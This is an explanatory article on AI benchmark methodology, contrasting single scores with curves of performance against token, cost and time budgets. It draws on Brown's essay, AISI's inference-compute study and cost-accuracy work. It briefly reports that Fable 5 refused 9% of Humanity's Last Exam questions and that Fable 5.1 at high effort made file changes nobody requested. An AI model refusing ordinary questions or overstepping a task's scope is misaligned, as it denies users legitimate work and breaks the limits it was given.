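# Single benchmark scores and performance curves: measuring AI models against tokens, cost and running time

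## What a benchmark score reports

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Developers and independent testers give the same tasks to different models and publish each model's score, often the percentage of tasks it got right. Most of these scores come from tests with a single limit on how much computation the model may use. Some researchers want to replace single scores with curves that show how the score changes as the limit rises.

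### From tasks to a number

The models discussed here are language models, programs that read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model produces its output one token at a time, and every token takes computation. Test-time compute is the computation a finished model uses on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more test-time compute than one that answers immediately.

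On many newer benchmarks, the model works as an agent. It acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results, chooses its next step, and repeats this until it finishes or something stops it. One such attempt is called a run. The software around the model is called the scaffold (many papers say "harness"). It supplies the tools, manages what the model keeps in memory when a run grows long, and determines when the run ends.

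One example is FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark from the company Proximal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI developer's report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks, such as porting a physics program from Fortran to Rust. Every model runs in Proximal's own scaffold and attempts each task five times. The strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task. Each run is scored from 0 to 1, and the published score is the mean. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57.

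Each of those ingredients is a choice, and the stopping rule is the easiest to overlook. It usually includes a budget, which limits the tokens, money or time for one attempt. Anthropic notes that scores on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were very sensitive to the time limits, which version 4.0 raised. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation, Anthropic dropped the usual six-hour limit. A ProgramBench score obtained without that limit measures something different from one obtained with it.

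### Three meanings of "single-shot"

Critics of "single-shot" scores may be objecting that the model gets only one attempt at each task, that it is tested at only one budget, or that only one number is published. A tester can fix any one of these problems and still have the other two.

A score from one attempt per task depends partly on luck. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so an agent that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of luck, and a published error margin shows how much remains. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, 15 times each, and it scored 55.8%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such an average, was 1.6 to 2 points for every model compared.

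Repetition only goes so far, though. Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks and the model makes *k* runs at each. Then

standard error = √((V + W/k) / n)

where V is how much the model's chance of success varies from task to task, and W is the average amount of luck within a task. More runs shrink W/k and leave V alone. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. V dominates there, and the standard error stayed at 3.5 to 4.5 points despite ten or more runs per task. Only more tasks would bring it down much. (The smaller margin on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is almost exactly what 660 to 990 independent coin tosses would give, so it probably leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.)

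Testing at only one budget is a different problem, because repeating the test doesn't show how the model would do at another budget. The order of two models can change with the budget. Anthropic's models have an effort setting that lets the user ask for more or less thinking. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists five levels for one of them, from low to max. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode v1.1, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 slightly ahead of its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium effort, and behind it at the three higher levels. The benchmark fails any solution that touches files outside the task, and at high effort Fable 5.1 more often added small changes that nobody had requested. Which model is the better coder on this benchmark therefore depends on the effort level. Measuring at several levels solves the problem, but it costs money.

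A budget cuts a run off at a set limit, while an effort setting changes how much work the model tends to do before it stops on its own. Published tests often vary the effort setting and keep the budget fixed.

Publishing a single number can be just a reporting problem, because the tester may already have detailed results but publish only the average. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 on FrontierSWE v2, but its runs varied widely, with 38% scoring above 0.8 and 5% failing outright. A model that scored 0.57 on every run would have the same average but would be quite different to work with. The tester can fix this with little effort by publishing the results of the existing runs.

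A curve of score against budget shows how a model scores at several budgets instead of one. Luck still affects each score, and accounting for it takes more runs than it would for a single score, because every point on the curve needs its own repeats.

### Running time, human time and release dates

Charts of AI performance often have time on the horizontal axis, which can mean running time, human time or the model's release date. Running time is how long the agent works on a task. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. The "time horizon", a common measure of how long a task models can manage, uses human time. Most charts of AI progress use the release date.

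Two models released only months apart can differ greatly in running time, even on tasks that would take a person the same time. In an early comparison, ARC Prize, an organization that tests models on visual puzzles, gave the same 400 puzzles to OpenAI's o1 and the company's older GPT-4o. GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, while o1 took 70 hours, 140 times as long.

Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it in a form a computer can check. This is also a running time, and readers can't work out from it how long mathematicians would need.

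The proposal is to plot performance against a budget of running time, tokens or money. Release dates still matter, because a chart by release date can mix the effects of better models and bigger budgets. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at maximum effort. The newer model scored 66 on the company's index and the older one 62, but the newer model also cost 20% more per task, despite a steep cut in one of its token prices. A chart by release date would show all four points as progress, though some of them may have come from spending more.

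### How o1 tied accuracy to compute

The link between score and test-time compute became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that o1 also learned through this training to catch its own mistakes and to switch approach when one was failing. The announcement included a two-panel chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for training in one panel and with the compute the finished model used on the exam in the other.

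Both panels had a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The points rose roughly along a straight line, which means approximately

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same *b* points. ARC Prize put it this way: compute has to grow exponentially for accuracy to grow linearly. With an invented value of 10 points for *b*, going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, and going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times. The line cannot go on forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and the formula describes only the range that someone has measured.

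At every point on that chart, o1 had a single attempt at each question, but its budget varied from point to point. The chart is therefore "single-shot" only if the term refers to attempts rather than budgets, which is one reason to keep the two senses apart.

Averaging over repeated runs leaves the expected score unchanged, but choosing one answer from many attempts can raise it, using more computation. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per question. It scored 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 12% with one attempt. A table with one score per model could correctly list any of the three o1 figures. The gain also depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

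A limit on submissions can matter as much as a limit on tokens. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same conditions as the human contestants. With the regular 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The second result depends on the contest's grading to find the good programs among thousands of bad ones, and most users have no equivalent way to check programs.

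A single score is a fair summary of a model if everyone who uses it gets about the same performance. That assumption is weaker now because test-time compute, the compute used on the task at hand, can vary from one question to the next, whereas a developer sets the training compute once for every user and task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times the normal amount of test-time compute on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on an intuitive one. Drawing on earlier work, he estimates that ten times more test-time compute often helps as much as three to ten times more compute in the main phase of training.

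### An example: 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. A table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and they are meant to be hard even for specialists. The same table lists 65.6% for Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

According to the page's one general footnote on budget, each score comes from the model's highest available effort setting unless otherwise marked in the table. One company's highest setting may cost several times as much as another's. The page gives no tokens, cost or running time for the exam, and refers readers to a separate system card for its methods. Anthropic's September system card gives a fuller account for the previous model, but the company may not have run the November test in the same way.

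| What a reader would need to know | Fable 5.2: product page, Anthropic | Fable 5.1: system card, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Highest available | Every level from low to max |
| Token limit per question | No figure | 1 million |
| Average cost per question | No figure | On a chart, for each effort level |
| Tools | "With tools" | Web search, web fetch, tool calls from code, code execution |
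| Attempts per question, error margin | No figure | No figure |
| Grader | No information | Another model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Guard against finding the answers online | No information | A list of blocked sources; a model reviews every transcript |

The token limit matters when comparing scores. According to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 3 million tokens, and it scored 64.7% with tools, within a point of Fable 5.1's 65.6%. If Fable 5.1's score comes from the September setup, the newer model had a third of that allowance, and comparing the scores alone misses most of the improvement. The limits don't show how many tokens either model used, since a limit only affects the questions on which a model reaches it.

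A score also depends on how refused questions are counted. Fable's safeguards pass many queries on biology and cybersecurity to other, less capable Claude models, and Anthropic reports the 74.2% with safeguards on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the original Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in independent tests. That is about as large as the gap between the scores of Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Across the benchmarks in the article, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when a second model answered in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in biology, so Fable 5.2 may well refuse a smaller share.

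Independent testing supplies part of the missing budget. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on the company's index of nine benchmarks, at an average of $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task; the median time for comparable models is 12.9 minutes. These averages cover the whole index, which includes long agent tasks as well as a refined version of the exam, so they don't show what the 74.2% score cost. They do show that the top score came from an expensive way of running the model. LeMagIT, a French trade publication, judged in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is worth using only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low.

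## The argument for plotting performance against budget

Publishing the budget next to the score would supply much of what the Fable 5.2 table leaves out. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, wants developers to go further. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an essay posted on X in June 2026, he argued that they should stop comparing models by one number per benchmark and instead plot performance against test-time compute. In a talk of the same title at the ICML machine-learning conference, he argued that single numbers obscure trends that matter for safety as well as capability.

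### Brown's premises

Brown's premise is that a model's score depends on how much compute it may use. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a podcast interview about the essay, he says that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have done little more with a budget of $10 million than with $10, whereas a current model can do far more with $10,000 than with $10.

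Brown doesn't claim this for every test. A person who has forgotten when Abraham Lincoln was born won't remember after a week of thought, and neither will a model, though a little thinking does help the model. Sudoku is the opposite, because a program can try random numbers, check them against the rules and start again, and given enough time it will solve any puzzle. Brown places every benchmark somewhere between these two, so his first premise holds strongly for some benchmarks and barely applies to others.

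The second premise is that testers can no longer practically reach the plateau, where more budget adds almost nothing to the score. If they could run each model until its score stopped rising, they could publish that final score without reporting a budget. Brown thinks this worked in 2022. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) describes how run lengths have grown since then: o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model for hours, and the agents of spring 2026 for days or weeks. OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so a month-long test would take up much of the time before the next release.

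Brown's best example is from geometry. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Other people then got GPT-5.5, which was already public, to produce the disproof by asking it for possible strategies and telling it to pursue a promising one. Brown guesses that a scaffold that pursued every strategy on the list would have cost between $1,000 and $100,000. If so, a public model could already do this and nobody had spent enough to find out. But the people who repeated the result knew that a disproof existed, which makes it much easier to recognize a promising strategy.

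Brown also relies on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which models were still improving at 100 million tokens. One of these is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder reported AISI's finding that even the best models had not plateaued on it. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) later found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off short of a full score.

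Brown's third premise is that stronger models gain more from long runs. Nobody could have built a scaffold that got a week of useful work out of GPT-3, but people do this with current models. If the trend continues, a score at a fixed budget will miss more of each new model's ability than of the last one's. Brown's conclusion, that single numbers are becoming less informative, depends more on this premise than on the other two.

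### GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4

Brown wrote the essay partly because of how people received GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opens with a grid of nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 on all of them, but by a median of only 3.7 percentage points. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0%. Brown recalls that for a few hours, until people had used the model, they doubted it was much better.

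He blames the table, which compared an older model on a large budget with a newer one on a smaller budget. At maximum settings, GPT-5.4 uses much more thinking time than GPT-5.5. He says GPT-5.5 is a substantial improvement when thinking time is held equal. OpenAI does report that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on all three of the coding benchmarks it discusses, and that the two models take the same time per token. It also charges more per token for GPT-5.5, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens.

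Brown works for the company that makes both models, which is a reason to look for outside measurements. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes one from Irregular, an AI security company that tested both models on 11 long cyberattack challenges. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 9%, and the average cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. Since

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

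these figures imply that an attempt cost roughly the same with either model (about 7% more with GPT-5.5, if the averages can be combined this way). At nearly equal cost, then, the newer model succeeded almost three times as often. That is the kind of gap Brown describes, though on a different test from those in the grid.

The example has limits as evidence for curves. GPT-5.5 led in every row, so the grid ranked the models correctly and at worst understated the gap between them. Testing both models at the same budget would have removed the mismatch without a curve.

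### What Brown asks for

Brown accepts that remedy. He told No Priors that testers should either set a benchmark budget in tokens, money or time, or plot performance as a function of compute. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, adds in its review of capability metrics that testers should ideally tell the agent its budget and the scoring rule in advance. A person plans a job differently with a week to do it than with a day, and an agent may too. METR notes that nobody knows how large this effect is.

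Brown asks AI laboratories to publish results with a compute axis and to take budgets into account in their policies for deciding whether a model is safe to release. He also wants benchmarks updated to reflect realistic use of large budgets. He says that researchers at the laboratories tend to agree with him but keep publishing the grid because readers expect it, and readers expect it because every laboratory publishes one. He calls this a "bad equilibrium" and hopes that an open appeal will help to end it.

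### Earlier plots of score against cost

The idea predates the essay. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and recorded cost as well as accuracy. The agents used methods such as debugging their own code or writing reflections on their mistakes. For comparison, the team built some very simple alternatives. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping when its code passes the example tests that come with the problem. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random with each try. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

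None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Two of them, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than one version of LDB at less than half the cost. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would have credited debugging and reflection with gains that simple repetition could match. The problems were easy and came with free example tests, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether the elaborate methods are worthwhile on harder ones.

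They worried that agents were overrated, while Brown mostly worries that models are underrated, but the two concerns overlap. Brown points out that anyone can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best answer, and publish a score that looks like progress. A plot of score against cost exposes this by placing the five-run system further to the right, where it may do no better than the original model would with five times the budget.

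More expensive models don't reliably score higher. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a follow-up project, plotted accuracy against cost on nine benchmarks to find the frontier, the models with the best accuracy at a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark. This is compatible with Brown's first premise, which is about giving more compute to the same model.

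ARC Prize adopted cost plots after testing an early version of o3. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results on 100 private puzzles. With 6 samples per puzzle, o3 solved 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle, using roughly 172 times the compute. Only the cheaper result fell within the spending limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard. ARC Prize could hire people to solve the puzzles for about $5 each. It declared that efficiency would be a required metric.

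Two points give a slope of about five percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, but they can't show whether the curve bends. The current chart, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, has more points. It plots score against cost per task and joins the points for one model at different reasoning levels. These lines typically flatten as cost rises, which is some evidence against Brown's second premise over the range the reasoning levels cover. Even so, Brown says in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited interview, that ARC was quick to move away from single numbers and that its kind of plot is the right way to measure any reasoning-heavy benchmark.

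### Parallel, diverging and crossing curves

If Brown is right that scores rise with budget, the relative positions of two models' curves determine whether a test at a single budget misleads. The table gives three invented pairs, with the older model's score first. Every curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, like o1's.

| Pair | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
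|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 40% and 50% | 50% and 60% | 60% and 70% |
| Diverging | 40% and 45% | 45% and 60% | 50% and 75% |
| Crossing | 50% and 40% | 55% and 55% | 60% and 70% |

With parallel curves, a test at any one budget gives the right order and the right gap, 10 points. It leaves out what the gap is worth in compute. If each tenfold increase in budget adds *b* points, the older model needs

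10^(gap / b)

times the budget to catch up. Here *b* is 10, so it needs ten times as much. If *b* were 5, the same 10 points would be worth a hundredfold difference. METR describes this case from the other side: if new models were only more efficient, by the same factor at every score, their curves would simply shift to the left, and the cost of reaching a fixed score would be an adequate measure of progress.

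When the curves diverge, the models rank in the same order at every budget, but the gap between them is 5, 15 or 25 points depending on the budget. Someone who tests at 1 million tokens will report a minor upgrade, and someone who tests at 100 million will report a major one. When the curves cross, the two testers name different winners, and both are correct for the budget they used.

The performance of all six invented models depends heavily on budget, yet in two of the three pairs the single-budget ranking is correct at every budget. So budget's effect on performance doesn't by itself show that published rankings are wrong. Brown's third premise rules out the parallel case. Either of the other two remains possible, depending on whether the newer model is already ahead at small budgets.

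The measured curves mostly look like the diverging pair. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, using the same scaffold and budgets. On every benchmark except HealthBench, a test of medical advice, newer models started to succeed at smaller budgets, improved faster from there and ended with higher scores. The team also analysed what the improvement consisted of, adding a set of short hacking challenges as a sixth benchmark. Newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks, solved them more reliably on five, and used fewer tokens on four. Token savings alone would have moved the curves to the left, while newly solvable tasks raise the level a curve can reach.

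Testing at a single small budget, then, usually understates progress between successive models from one developer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same pattern of growing gains, but also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the test suite. Fable 5.1 falls behind Fable 5 on FrontierCode at higher effort, which is the opposite of what Brown's third premise would suggest. There is less reason to expect the diverging pattern between models from different developers, so their curves seem more likely to cross.

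Comparing models at unequal budgets can mislead even when their curves are parallel. If the older model in the first row gets 10 million tokens and the newer one gets 1 million, both score 50%. Brown sees this error in the GPT-5.5 grid.

### Objections

The far end of a curve may matter little to most people, because they run a model on its default settings. Brown conceded to No Priors that waiting a week for an answer isn't practical, that people work best by going back and forth quickly with a model, and that users have been striking about the right balance. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish testing for researchers, who want to know what improved a model, from testing for a company choosing a model for a product, which wants to know what it will cost in that product. A score at the default setting, with its price, may be all the company needs. A curve with the default marked on it would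 give the company the same figures and also show whether paying for more effort is worthwhile. In safety testing and research mathematics, the question is what a model can do for someone willing to spend a thousand times as much, and a score at the default setting is little help in answering it.

The objection that measuring is expensive is harder to answer. Brown himself estimates, in a quote in the newsletter Signal to Noise, that accurate tests can take dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. At $1 million of compute per query, 30 queries on each of 300 problems would cost $9 billion for one model on one benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that even with a limit of $4 per task, running one agent once through the more than 2,000 tasks of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, could cost over $8,000.

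Nearly all of this expense comes from the largest budget, though. If a tester measures at budgets spaced ten times apart, with equal repeats and every run using its full allowance, all the smaller budgets together add about 11% to the cost of the largest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). A developer that already tests at high effort could therefore add the rest of the curve cheaply. Extending the curve beyond its present budget would be expensive, and spending more would not shorten a run that has to last a month. Brown suggests measuring the slope as far as one can afford and projecting it onward, but he says there has been little research on how well this works. AISI is developing such forecasts. A projection would miss a plateau just beyond the last measurement.

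Some testers defend a common fixed budget as fair because every model gets the same allowance. AISI has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens when estimating how long a cyber task models can complete, saying that the limit keeps the estimates measurable and comparable across models. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the method can't produce a figure. A shared limit removes the mismatch in the GPT-5.5 grid. It shows how the models rank at that limit, and if the curves flatten early, as METR points out, one such score is enough for most purposes. If the curves diverge, the size of the lead still depends on where the tester set the limit, and AISI says that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend keeping budgets matched and repeating the comparison over a wide range of them.

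## How a performance curve is measured

A tester who wants scores at many budgets can run the model separately at each one, or run it only at the largest and use the records to work out what it had achieved at each smaller one. McFadyen and colleagues used the second method in their study for AISI. Several of their choices besides the budget affect the shape of the curve.

### What happens during a run

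The study's main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) and SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems). Every run had a cap on the total tokens the model read and wrote. The cap was 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three. Testers have usually allowed only about 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam. The study also reused AISI's earlier hacking tests, which had caps of 50 and 100 million tokens.

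No model can read a run of that length all at once, and the limit for some of the six is as low as 200,000 tokens. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model write a summary, replaced the older material with it, and continued the run.

The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the scaffold prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. Some models would otherwise have kept submitting the same answer until the tokens ran out. So when a model made three or more submissions in a row with no other work between them, a second model compared them, and the run ended if they were equivalent.

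Each model did ten runs of every task, for a total of almost 24,000 runs across all models and tasks. In five of the ten, the model received only an acknowledgement that its answer had been saved. In the other five, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct (oracle feedback), and the run ended at the first correct answer.

### From runs to a curve

For each run, McFadyen and colleagues take the score that the run finally gets credit for, *s*, and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, κ. On most of the benchmarks, *s* is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. HealthBench gives partial credit, and there *s* is the best score among the submissions. The curve for run *i* at a budget of *t* tokens is

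Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise

and the performance curve is the average over all *N* runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

In an invented example, three of five runs solve a task, after 0.4, 3 and 12 million tokens, and the other two never solve it. At 1 million tokens only one run has succeeded, so the curve is at 20%. It is at 40% at 5 million tokens and 60% at 30 million. The curve for this single task rises in three steps, but averaging over a hundred tasks makes it nearly smooth.

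When a task gives partial credit, the formula slightly understates performance at small budgets. A run that scored 0.3 after 1 million tokens and 0.5 after 8 million counts as zero at any budget below 8 million, even though it had a usable answer at 1 million.

### The slope at the cap

The right-hand end of the curve shows whether a larger budget would probably have raised the score further. If the curve is still rising there, AISI treats the final score as a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

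slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here *y* is the height of the curve in percentage points. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They describe a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase as weak remaining growth.

The measure is unstable when there are few runs. Suppose the tester of the invented task had set the cap at 20 million tokens. The curve is at 40% at 10 million tokens and 60% at 20 million, so the slope is 20 / 0.301, or about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. With a cap of 30 million, the curve is at 60% at both 15 million and 30 million, so the slope is zero. The runs are the same in both cases, but the success at 12 million tokens falls inside the last doubling only when the cap is 20 million.

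Real benchmarks have many more runs, but the 1-point threshold is also low. On 100 tasks with five runs each, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to pass it. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so a single late success adds 5.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, is one task with 32 steps. If one of the five runs completes one more step during the last doubling, the slope is about 2 points, and the model counts as still improving. The finding that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens could in principle depend on very small late gains, and the label "still improving" doesn't show how steep their curves were.

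A flat end to the curve can also mislead, because a run's score stays constant on the curve after the run stops. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98% of runs stopped because the model was repeating itself, and only 2% used their whole token budget. The plateau there mostly shows that models ran out of new answers under this scaffold, not that they used millions more tokens without improving. A scaffold that was better at prompting new approaches might have raised their scores. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback did use the whole budget.

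How many runs are enough depends on how much a model's results vary. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents five times in each of 432 configurations on four scientific tasks. In 42% of the configurations, some runs finished and others didn't. On the three tasks that they pooled, real differences between configurations explained 46% of the variation in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and luck explained the rest. If *r* is that share, the reliability of an average over *n* runs is

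n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With *r* at 0.46 and five runs, this gives 0.81, just over the usual standard of 0.8. Reaching that standard takes six or seven runs if failed attempts are included. These figures apply to comparing configurations on one task, and a benchmark with many tasks needs fewer runs of each. For a curve on a single long task such as The Last Ones, five runs seem to be a minimum.

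### Credit for the best answer so far

A curve built this way cannot fall if no score is below zero, because it is the average of the runs' lines, and each line steps up at most once and otherwise stays level.

Counting a task as solved if any submitted answer is correct is reasonable with oracle feedback, since the run ends at the first correct answer. Without feedback, a model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the curve will still count the task as solved. A user couldn't tell that, say, the third of eight answers was correct, and would most likely take the last.

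McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models settled on correct answers and kept them. That can only be true when runs are scored by their last submission, because their figures show a gain of 12.7 points after the first. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

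A curve that gives credit for the best answer so far therefore measures whether a correct answer turns up within the budget. This is useful when a good answer is easy to recognize, as when a hacker gets into a system. It is a poor guide to what a patient would get from a medical chatbot, because the patient may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

### Resubmission and feedback

Allowing more than one submission raised the share of tasks solved on all five benchmarks. The gain in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the share solved on the first submission and the highest share reached later. A HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median of 0.38.

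| Benchmark | Gain, all runs | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Gains of this size could easily decide a comparison between two models if one tester allowed resubmission and the other didn't. Readers often can't find out whether resubmission was allowed. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 28 didn't disclose the number of submissions and 42 gave no token limit.

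Oracle feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, since a model that learns after each guess whether it was right could work through the options. Models with feedback used slightly more submissions to find the answer, which suggests that feedback helped mainly by keeping them searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success. On Terminal-Bench, feedback seems to have saved effort instead, since models needed 5 submissions to achieve 90% of their total gain with it and 14 without it.

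A test should include oracle feedback only if the model would have it in use. A programmer can run a program's tests, and a mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof. Users have no such check for open-ended expert questions, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence about performance in ordinary use.

### One long run or several short ones

Resubmission spends the budget serially, within one run. A tester can also spend it in parallel, on several independent runs, and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If each run has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

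1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the invented example, one run in five had solved the task by 1 million tokens, so *p* is 0.2 at that budget. Five runs of 1 million tokens each then have a 67% chance of producing at least one solution. One run of 5 million tokens uses the same number of tokens and has a 40% chance. But if the tester cuts the runs to 0.3 million tokens each, none of them succeeds, however many there are.

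The 67% is the chance that at least one of the five answers is right. Someone still has to pick it out, and choosing at random gives a right answer only 20% of the time. If the answers are programs, tests can be used to find a right one. A majority vote can also work if the wrong answers are all different, as they often are when the answer is a number. If the model tends to repeat the same mistake, the vote will select that wrong answer.

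The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is usually false across a benchmark. If a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, its success rate is 20% whether it gets one run at each task or fifty.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. The first two columns of figures below give the share of tasks solved when the total budget equals each benchmark's cap. The last column gives the total budget at which ten runs begin to do better than one.

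| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helps most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where an attempt can be short. On the other three, the model has to build on its own work over many steps, and ten short runs are no better than one long run until the total budget is close to the cap. Newer models generally gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten runs than with one.

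The two benchmarks with the large gains are also the two graded by a language model. Grading errors could explain some of the gains, because each extra attempt adds another chance that the grader passes a wrong answer, and the same formula applies to these errors. To check, the team had two stronger models regrade a sample. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original grader had passed 1 wrong answer out of 2,186. At that rate, ten attempts would inflate the score by at most about half a point, far less than the 19 points in the table.

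The comparison is less reassuring for HealthBench, where the original grader's scores were more than 0.2 too high on 17% of the submissions and more than 0.2 too low on 18%. Taking the best of ten attempts favours those scored too high, so some of the 28-point gain is probably noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, but they would do so in a plain average, not in a best-of-ten score. Crediting a run with its best answer so far also favours answers that were scored too high.

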